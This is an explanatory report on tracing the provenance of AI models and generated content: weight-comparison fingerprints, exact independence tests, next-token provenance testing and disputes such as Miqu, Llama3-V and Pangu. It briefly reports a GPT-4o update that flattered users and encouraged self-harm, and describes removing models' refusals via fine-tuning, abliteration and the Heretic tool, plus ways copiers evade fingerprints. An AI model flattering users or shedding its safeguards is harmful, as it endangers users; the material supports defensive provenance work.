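# Tracing AI models and their outputs when users cannot be trusted

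## What is released, how it can be misused, and what a test must show

The provenance, or history, of an AI model includes who trained it, which earlier model they started from, and who has had it since. The provenance of a text, picture or recording includes whether a person or a model made it. Users can easily lose or falsify these histories, because anyone with a copy of a model can rename its files, and generated text shows no outward sign of its source. Researchers in machine learning and cryptography have therefore built tests that try to recover the history from the model or content itself, for cases where users cannot be trusted to report it truthfully.

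Commercial worries drive much of this work. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such tests, cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that has spent that much wants to know when somebody else sells its model. The survey also mentions criminals who use generated text for automated fraud. In those cases, a test is meant to identify who is responsible.

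Four parties recur in this report. The provider makes a model and releases it. A user receives the model, or access to it, and may break the terms of release. A verifier, who may be the provider, an online platform, a court's expert or a regulator, runs a test afterwards. The fourth party is the people a user deceives with generated content, who usually have no dealings with the provider and have only the content. A reseller may also stand between the provider and the user. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies of hosted language models, points out that a customer who buys through a reseller cannot check which model is answering without extra machinery.

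### Three forms of release

Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, its weights, until its answers are good. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so the forms of release differ mainly in who holds the weights.

In a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send prompts over the internet. The provider also runs the gateway that checks who is calling, limits how often they call, applies content rules and bills them. According to Zhou and colleagues, this gateway determines what a user can observe, which may be only the text or may include the model's probabilities and response times. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators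 found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Some providers hand the weights to recipients they have chosen, such as a bank or hospital that wants the model on machines it controls, a partner trying out an early version, or a company that has bought a licence. The provider knows who each recipient is, has a contract with each, and can build a small difference into each copy, but it can no longer see what the recipients do. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way of marking licensees' copies, assumes that a dishonest licensee may alter the weights at will and may try to erase or forge the mark. In theory, a provider could retain some control by keeping some layers of the model on its own server or locking the model to certified hardware. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet understands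 how easily users of a large model could reconstruct the missing layers, and they expect hardware locks to suit niche uses at best.

Open weights are the third form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that users can then modify it without restriction. This is true technically, but a licence may still impose legal conditions. The licence for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in any commercial product that uses it, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. For most other purposes, the provider has given up control. Users can switch off any filter outside the model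 and train away its refusals, and nobody can monitor them centrally. The provider also cannot recall the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

A licence is of little use to a provider that cannot recognise its own model in somebody else's product. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation of sixteen open-weight models, comprising ten widely downloaded text models from 2025 and six image and video models, most of them well known for their use in deepfakes. None of the documentation mentioned any method for establishing a model's origin as a safety measure, though developers may use methods they do not disclose.

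### Redistribution

The simplest misuse is to upload a model without the right to share it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner that had early access. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and another from 2024, in which a team released Llama3-V as its own work although it was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team withdrew the model after outsiders noticed. A user can also run a copied model behind their own paid service, where outsiders see only its answers.

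People seldom pass on a model unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of new examples, which changes the weights a little or a lot. Quantisation rounds the weights coarsely so that each takes fewer bits to store, say 4 instead of 16, and a large model can fit on a laptop. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Each method produces a derived model. Almost all of its weights differ from the original's, so a search for an exact copy will miss it.

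Distillation passes on a model's abilities without its weights. The user sends the hosted model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. *VertMark* (2026), a proposal for marking specialised language models, treats this separately from theft of the weights, because a thief who has the weights can prune, quantise or fine-tune them, while someone who can only send queries must train a substitute, which need not share any weights with the original. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had distilled leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

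A company may have permission to derive its model from another company's. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it had built on. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and found an identifier that began "kimi-k2p5". He was lucky, because Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon did so for Composer 2. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, at first said there might be a licence violation. It then announced, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A technical test that linked the two models would have been correct, but it would not have justified accusing Cursor of theft.

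*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on ownership marks for neural networks that process graphs, states that a passed test alone does not establish legal title, copying or a breach of licence, and that a failed test does not disprove the claimant's ownership.

### Manipulation

Other users misuse only the model's outputs, presenting generated content as a person's work or as a genuine recording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remains limited. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) describes hurried phone calls in which the caller uses a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble. It also lists faked grassroots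 support, in which one operator poses as many people.

Recipients have little more than a recording or a post. They do not know which provider to ask about it, and a user who wants to deceive them will choose a model that leaves no mark if one is available.

### How uncensored models spread

Some redistribution is public and can be counted. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) examines copies of open-weight models that people have modified to remove their trained refusal of harmful requests. The usual techniques are fine-tuning on examples of compliance and "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and suppresses it.

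The researchers searched Hugging Face by keyword in several languages and checked everything that 15 prolific producers had published, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories (published folders of files). GPT-5, a language model, sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies of such models (about 2.4 for every original), 547 held merges and 178 held datasets.

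Producers and redistributors are largely separate groups. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of them takes requests from the public and works semi-automatically. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Production has become easier since late 2025, when a tool called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with a single typed command. Producers made about 89 originals a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

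A provider trying to trace its model will probably encounter a quantised copy, published by someone who never dealt with the provider or perhaps even with the person who altered the model. Taking down the source does little to remove such copies. One of the three large redistributors, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, and 10a Labs report that these remain available as further copies elsewhere. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others from the same uploader still there in November. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored".

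The counts are of repositories, so they may include the same weights more than once, and nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. I think the keyword search leaves a larger gap, because it finds only models whose publishers advertise what they have done.

The researchers' data does not include people who sell a renamed copy of a model as original work. Even among openly published models, the researchers could not identify the base model in 777 repositories, about 6% of the total, mostly because the repackager had renamed the copy and had not said which model it came from.

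### Four questions, and what the verifier can see

These misuses give a verifier four different things to find out:

1. Does this model derive from mine?
2. Who leaked it?
3. Did someone train this model on my model's outputs?
4. Did my model make this content?

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) separates three of these questions but leaves out which user leaked the model. That question must be asked separately because a trait shared by every copy cannot tell the copies apart. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025), a method for marking models distributed to many users, is motivated by this limitation of ordinary fingerprints, which can show who owns a model but not which user leaked it.

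How much a verifier can establish depends on its access to the suspect model. With weight access, also called white-box access, it can read the model's weights and compute anything from them. With query access, or black-box access, it can only send prompts and read the answers, perhaps with some probabilities attached. The type of access may change during a dispute. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* has the owner first query a suspicious public service, then rely mainly on the weights during adjudication, where obtaining them is common practice.

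Answering questions about content doesn't require access to a suspect model, but it often requires the provider's help. *VOW* (2026), a scheme for checking text for hidden signals, covers the case where an organisation holds a text and the provider holds the secret key needed for the check. Whoever runs the detector may have a stake in the audit's result, so the scheme assumes they may cheat.

### Tokens, keys and signatures

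A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and from h it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Xu and colleagues,

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are weights in the model's last layer and softmax is a function that converts any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. The system picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

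Entropy measures how open the choice of token is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has probability 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Hidden signals that work by nudging these choices are therefore harder to embed in text where entropy is low.

A secret key is a long random number known only to its holder. A public procedure that uses the key produces results outsiders cannot predict, so a provider can publish how its mark works without revealing where the mark is.

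A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. Hashes therefore identify only exact copies of a model, and even a single round of quantisation changes the hash. Jain and colleagues suggest attaching a hash of the weights to each answer from a hosted model so that users would notice a substitution, but users would have to trust the provider to report the hash honestly. A provider can also commit to a secret test by publishing the test's hash before releasing its model. When it later reveals the test, anyone can verify that it did not invent the test after looking at the suspect model.

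A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anybody can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. Under C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a media file carries a record, and each party that changes the content signs that record.

### Two meanings of "fingerprint"

Researchers disagree about what "fingerprint" and "watermark" mean. Liu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for a trait that a model already has and "watermark" for any deliberately embedded signal. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for every method of identifying a model, whether "intrinsic" or "invasive", and keep "text watermarking" for methods that trace content. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* trains a secret prompt and answer into the model, calls that a fingerprint, and says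 in a footnote that others abuse the word "watermark". Liu and colleagues note that another paper calls much the same mechanism a "backdoor watermark".

Their own division suits a verifier better because it separates what a provider must do before release from what it can still do afterwards. A model fingerprint is a distinctive trait that the verifier finds without altering the model. A planted response is a secret prompt and answer that the provider trains into the model before release. A recipient mark distinguishes each recipient's copy from the others. A content watermark is a hidden signal in generated text, images or sound.

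### What a positive result is worth

Nearly all of these tests produce a score, and someone must decide how high a score counts as a match. The p-value helps with this decision by giving the probability that an innocent item, meaning an unrelated model or a human-written text, would score at least as high as the one under test. A p-value of 0.001 means that about one innocent item in a thousand would score that high, not that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be guilty. The p-value is also only as reliable as the assumptions about how innocent items score. For example, two developers' models may resemble each other simply because they were trained on similar data.

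Once the verifier has fixed a threshold, the test has a detection rate (the share of true cases it catches) and a false-positive rate (the share of innocent items it wrongly flags). Raising the threshold lowers both.

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 texts, of which 1% are generated. The test catches 90% of the generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 generated texts correctly, and 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones wrongly. More than half of the 18,900 accusations are false, although the test errs on only one human text in a hundred. In general, if a share π of the items are true cases, d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

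πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With the numbers above, this comes to about 48%. Lowering f to 0.01% raises it to 99%. Applying the original test to a set of texts in which half are generated also raises it to 99%. Investigators might have such a set if they had other grounds for suspicion.

The same arithmetic applies to models. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. At a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, every million comparisons between unrelated models would produce about 100 false matches. A provider that searches a whole platform for the best match therefore needs a much smaller p-value than one that tests a single model it already suspects.

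## Comparing the weights of two models

The simplest test for a copied model is to compare file hashes, which match only if the files' contents are identical, regardless of their names. The check takes seconds and practically never flags a model that isn't a copy, so a platform can run it on every upload. But any change to the contents defeats it, even saving the same numbers in another file format. A provider can add the hashes of known compressed copies to its list, but anyone can make a new one that isn't listed.

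The other tests in this section compare the two models' weights, so they can't be run on a suspect model offered only as a hosted service until its owner hands over the weights. They also can't detect distillation, because a distilled model shares no weights with the original.

### Direct comparison

A verifier can write each model's weights as one long list and measure the angle between the two lists, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Models that started from different random weights have a similarity close to 0. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, found that the direction of a model's weights settles during its original training and hardly changes during later fine-tuning. When they continued training a model with an extra loss term that pushed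 its weights away from their old direction, this damaged the model.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests direct weight comparison on seven families of open-weight models, each with a base model and its fine-tuned, merged or otherwise altered variants. At a threshold of 0.5, the comparison recognised 91.7% of 84 related pairs and wrongly linked none of 588 unrelated pairs. The test excluded quantised variants because their storage format does not allow the comparison.

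But a copier can change the direction without any training. Each feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and combines them in a weighted sum. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so a copier who swaps two units, along with the weights leading into and out of each, changes the list of weights but not the model's answers. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the new weights and the originals fell to 0.04.

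### Quantities that survive reordering and rotation

Attention, the other main kind of layer, determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. The model holds a list of numbers for each token, say xᵢ for token i. It multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a "query" and xⱼ by a matrix W_K to get a "key", then multiplies the query by the key. Leaving aside position encoding and a constant factor, the attention score is

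score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ.

The score depends on the two matrices only through their product. A copier can therefore pick any invertible matrix R, replace W_Q with W_Q R and W_K with W_K R⁻ᵀ (the transpose of R's inverse), and leave every score as it was:

(W_Q R)(W_K R⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q R R⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Here is an example with two-by-two matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

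- Original: W_Q = [1 2; 3 1] and W_K = [2 0; 1 1], so W_Q W_Kᵀ = [2 3; 6 4].
- Let R = [0 −1; 1 0], a quarter turn. For a rotation, R⁻ᵀ is the same as R.
- Copy: W_Q R = [2 −1; 1 −3] and W_K R = [0 −2; 1 −1]. Their product is again [2 3; 6 4].

The cosine similarity between the old and new W_Q is 0, since 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 3×1 + 1×(−3) = 0, and it is also 0 for W_K. A direct comparison would therefore score this copy like an unrelated model, but comparing the products would reveal the copying. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This leaves the copier fewer choices of R, but the product stays the same for all of them.

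The copier can still evade the comparison in one way, by reordering the entries of the token lists xᵢ throughout the model. This reorders the rows and columns of the product, which becomes [4 6; 3 2] in the example.

In *HuRef*, a later version of the 2023 work, Zeng, Wang and colleagues close the loophole by multiplying the product on both sides by the model's own lists for a fixed set of tokens, so that the two reorderings cancel. They build two more such terms, one from the other pair of attention matrices and one from the feed-forward weights. Publishing these terms could leak information about the model, so they also convert the terms into a picture of a dog. A provider can publish the picture with a cryptographic proof that it computed the picture honestly. Related models should get similar dogs. In a trial with 72 people, 94.74% of answers were correct, although the image generator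 sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models.

*HuRef* does well on ordinary derivatives. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), it identified the right base model for all 48 derived models from six families. Deciding whether a suspect derives from any known model is harder. Tang and colleagues tested *HuRef* on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and it recognised 93.9% of the related pairs and matched none of the unrelated ones. However, it fails after long further training. Llemma, a mathematical model, descends from Llama 2 after at least 700 billion tokens of extra training, and *HuRef* gave it a score of only 0.016, while direct comparison still gave 0.51. The *HuRef* score is probably lower because multiplying several altered matrices together compounds the changes.

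*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that uses singular values instead. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. For the product above they are about 7.96 and 1.26, and reordering its rows and columns does not change them. GhostSpec computes the singular values of two attention products in every layer, keeps the largest, and compares the models layer by layer. If one model has more layers, an alignment procedure finds the best sequence of matches and penalises gaps.

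Large singular values tend to change little during later training. GhostSpec gave Llemma a score of 0.95 and a merged model 0.98. It gave 0.89 and 0.90 to two versions of Llama 2 that researchers had pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the network) and then retrained. Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs and report an F1 of 0.987 (F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither). They chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same 55 pairs, so results on new pairs will probably be somewhat worse.

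In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues proposed a still more compact method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. It takes one matrix from each feed-forward layer and computes a single number for how evenly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. It then divides the layers, in order, into eight groups, averages the numbers within each group, and takes the squared correlation between the two models' eight averages. The verifier doesn't have to run either model or choose any inputs.

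In tests by He and colleagues on 29 pairs of models, the method completely separated related pairs from unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which its makers trained on more than five trillion further tokens, still scored 0.97 against its base model. Quantised models scored at least 0.91, and a Mistral model with six of its 32 layers removed scored 0.92. They did not test the method on merged models.

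The method did worse on a larger set of 120 pairs. At a threshold of 0.9, it recognised 90% of the 30 related pairs and wrongly linked four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.4%). If the eight averages were independent random noise, the squared correlation would exceed 0.9 only about three times in ten thousand, so unrelated models evidently share some of their profile from first layer to last. Evading the method also does fairly little harm to the model. He and colleagues altered a few dominant directions in a derived model, which lowered its score to 0.891, just under the threshold, and raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 3.1%.

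### Comparing internal activations

A verifier can run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations, the numbers computed inside each model, instead of their weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with 200 questions. It builds a table for each model of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions, then measures how well the two tables agree. Reordering the units inside either model does not affect the result. In the paper's tests, models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24.

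Tang and colleagues could not reproduce that gap. On their 672 unrelated pairs REEF averaged 0.73, and every one of them exceeded 0.5, the level below which REEF's makers regard models as unrelated. They found two causes:

- The similarity formula is biased when there are few questions and many activations. With 200 samples of 8,192 random numbers each, two sets with no connection at all scored 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001.
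- Trained models really do resemble each other. Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The same architectures with fresh random weights averaged 0.46, so training adds to a resemblance that is partly there from the start.

A high REEF score alone is poor evidence of copying. In Wang and colleagues' results, REEF also gave Mistral-7B a similarity of 0.83 with the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B, close to the 0.85 between Mistral-7B and one of its derivatives. However, REEF picked the right base for all 48 models in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, so it may still be useful for ranking candidate base models.

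Tang and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, uses what they call a computational trajectory, which is how activations change from layer to layer. For each input and each layer, it records three numbers: the size of the layer's change relative to its input, how that differs from the previous layer's value, and how far the activations have moved from where they began. It subtracts the average over all inputs, so that only differences between inputs count, and compares the results by cosine similarity. Reordering does not affect the three numbers, because they are all lengths or differences of lengths.

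The table gives their results for four methods. Vicuna is a lightly fine-tuned Llama 2. The pruned model is Sheared-Llama-1.3B, which has about a fifth of Llama 2's parameters. The last two columns use the 0.5 threshold. Direct comparison has fewer pairs than the other methods because of the quantised models.

| Method | Vicuna | Llemma | Pruned model | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
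|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.999 | 0.508 | 0.022 | 91.7% | 0% |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 0.016 | 0.289 | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.573 | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectories | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 100% | 0% |

The trajectory method made no mistakes, but the 672 unrelated pairs come from seven model families, which can be paired in only 21 ways. That is too few to show that the false-positive rate is low enough for searching a whole platform.

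The test also worked on a merged model, with an average score of 0.81 between a Japanese model and the three parents it was merged from. All three parents descend from Mistral-7B, so the score shows that the merged model belongs to that family, but not that the test can identify which members of the family were merged.

The owner must keep the inputs secret. Tang and colleagues simulated a copier who knew the method and trained a model to evade it. Similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the copier's own inputs but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's private inputs. An owner who has to disclose them in a lawsuit would need new ones for the next case.

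### A test with an exact p-value

Researchers estimated the false-positive rates of the methods so far by trying them on samples of models they chose. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the rate from the randomness of the initial weights. It tests whether two models started from independent random weights. If they did, they count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other's outputs.

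Before training, a developer sets the weights in each layer to random numbers, so no hidden unit in a layer differs systematically from the others. If the units had started in a different order, the usual training methods would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Every ordering of the finished model's units was therefore equally likely.

This gives the verifier a way to create fair comparisons without training anything:

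1. Measure how similar the provider's model is to the suspect, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the units of the provider's model at random and measure again. Do this T times.
3. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as similar to the suspect as the real one. Ties aside, the p-value is (1 + that count) / (T + 1).

If the suspect is independent, the real ordering is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones, so with 99 shuffles it has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If the suspect started from the provider's weights, its unit 512 will still resemble the provider's unit 512, and the real ordering will fit the suspect far better than the shuffled ones.

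The p-value is exact because it relies only on this symmetry. Similar training data may give two models similar units, but it can't cause those units to be numbered the same way. The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect model was made, so it holds whether or not the model's owner is honest. But the provider's own model must have had ordinary training, which rules out, for instance, setting each unit's learning rate according to its number.

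Shuffling is slow if one wants very small p-values, since 99 shuffles can never give less than 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and check whether the pairing follows the original numbering. If unit i is paired with unit π(i) and there are h units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

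r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

Suppose there are four units, and the best pairing keeps the first two in place but swaps the last two. Then r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For independent models all 24 possible pairings are equally likely, and four of them score 0.8 or more, so p = 4/24, or about 0.17. This is weak evidence, but real layers have thousands of units, and the p-value for a true copy becomes extremely small. For layers that large, the test uses a standard approximation instead of counting pairings. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

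Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, and each had a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest their software could represent. The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. As a harder check on false positives, they trained two models on the same data in the same way, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not identify the two as related.

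Because these p-values are so small, a provider could search a whole platform for derivatives of its model. With a threshold of one in a trillion, it could compare its model with a million others and expect almost no false matches, while still detecting derivatives like those in the study.

A copier can defeat the exact test, however, by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which destroys the numbering and makes the model pass as independent. Zhu and colleagues' second test still works after such shuffling. Modern feed-forward layers use two matrices, "gate" and "up", and a copier apparently has to shuffle both in the same way to preserve the model's behaviour. The second test pairs the two models' hidden units twice, once from each matrix's activations, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Nobody has proved that its p-values are exact, but they behaved as if they were on the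 141 independent model pairs, and all 69 related pairs again had p-values at the software's limit.

This test also works across different architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when pruning that model to make Llama 3.2-3B. It still worked after the researchers attacked it by replacing a feed-forward layer with one trained from scratch to imitate the original. They tried this on each of the 32 layers, one at a time, and the weakest result was still about 10⁻²⁶. They did not test ordinary merged models, although the exact test's matching statistic found the shared parts of a hybrid with some layers from Mistral-7B.

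Neither test shows which of two related models descended from the other, or whether both descended from a third. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. From that result alone, a verifier could not say whether Miqu descended from Llama 2, Llama 2 from Miqu, or both from a third model.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 team, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, said that Llama3-V was their model with the variable names changed, and that it behaved as if someone had added a little random noise to the weights. They also pointed out that it could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill that came from scans they had labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V's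 developers first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Within days, two of them apologised to the MiniCPM team, said that the third had written the code, and withdrew the model.

Adding a little noise changes every weight and the file hash but barely changes the direction of the weights, so comparing the weights directly would still link the two models. That link would have proved little here, because both models openly used Meta's Llama 3 for language and most of their weights would have matched even if both teams had been honest. Only matches in the parts that the MiniCPM team had trained itself could show copying from MiniCPM. The bamboo characters were evidence that those parts had been copied, and the apology confirmed it.

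### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The second dispute is unresolved. In mid-2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for any given token. A developer can build one cheaply by duplicating the feed-forward blocks of an ordinary model and training it further. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had done this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Liu and colleagues, the group computed statistics of the attention matrices in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sequences.

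Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this. It said that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Huawei's own Ascend chips, that the model was not the result of further training on another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. A reply in the Pangu team's name also objected that the method gave high correlations for other companies' models.

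Wang and colleagues later examined the case with GhostSpec. Pangu Pro MoE scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 against a mathematics model derived from it. Both scores are higher than the 0.87 that Qwen2.5-14B's coding variant scored against its base. A second method, using different properties of the attention weights, therefore found the same family, but they call this a potential connection that needs further evidence.

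Their caution is justified, because the same comparison gave 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and are not known to be related. GhostSpec provides no p-value, and its threshold is based on pairs built around two much smaller models, so it is unknown how often an independently trained model of Pangu's size would score 0.93. Pangu's weights are public, and an exact test on the parts that Huawei allegedly copied would give much stronger evidence, provided that nobody had reordered them. Proof that Pangu descends from Qwen2.5-14B would contradict Huawei's account of how it trained Pangu. It would not show that Huawei had no right to use Qwen's weights, because the model's licence, Apache 2.0, allows anyone to build on it if they keep its notices.

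## Recognising a hosted model from its ordinary answers

Outsiders could compare Pangu's weights with Qwen's because Huawei had published Pangu's. When a company offers a suspect model only as a hosted service, the verifier can compare only answers. If the original model's developer also planted no secret responses before release, the verifier has to look for similarities in how the two models answer. These usually exist because fine-tuning changes only part of a model's behaviour. But unrelated models also often agree because they learned from similar text, so the verifier must show that the similarities are more than coincidence.

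### Comparing next tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use the shortest possible answers, single tokens. Their tester has five steps:

1. Write a few thousand short prompts that could continue in many ways. Theirs are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
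2. Send every prompt to the suspect, to the suspected parent and to a set of control models, which are models of a similar kind that cannot be the suspect's ancestors. Record each model's most likely next token. If the host picks tokens at random, the verifier has to repeat each prompt and take the most frequent answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect gives the same token as the suspected parent, and how often it gives the same token as each control.
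4. For each control, calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with that control.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons, and report a derived model only if every comparison passes.

The correction matters because each added comparison raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk, carry a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. The tester uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. With ten controls, the smallest must not exceed 0.05/10, the next 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

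Suppose a verifier sends 3,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of them and with the closest of ten controls on 55%. The average of the two rates is 58.5%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 3000) ≈ 0.0127,

or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap of 7 points is 5.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. That is far below even the strictest limit of 0.005, and the other controls agree with the suspect less often, so their p-values are smaller still. The verifier concludes that the suspect resembles the suspected parent more than it resembles any control. (The formula treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. They come from the same set, so the true error is probably a little smaller.)

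### The choice of controls

The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for a poor choice of controls. Unrelated models can agree more often than the suspect and parent do in this example. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks, pairs of base models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64%.

Suppose the verifier adds an eleventh control, trained on much the same data as the suspected parent, and the suspect agrees with it on 61% of prompts. The smallest gap between the parent and any control shrinks to 1 percentage point, or 0.8 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.21, so the suspect's 62% agreement with the parent no longer supports an accusation.

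Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced a false match of this kind with real models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They compared two Pythia models that the research group EleutherAI had trained separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection without its duplicates. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned derivative on only 77%. No control exceeded 65%, so the test wrongly indicated that one model was derived from the other, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the Pile, which may have raised the agreement. A third model trained on the Pile would have been a better control, but companies seldom publish a second training run on the same data.

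### How often the tester is right

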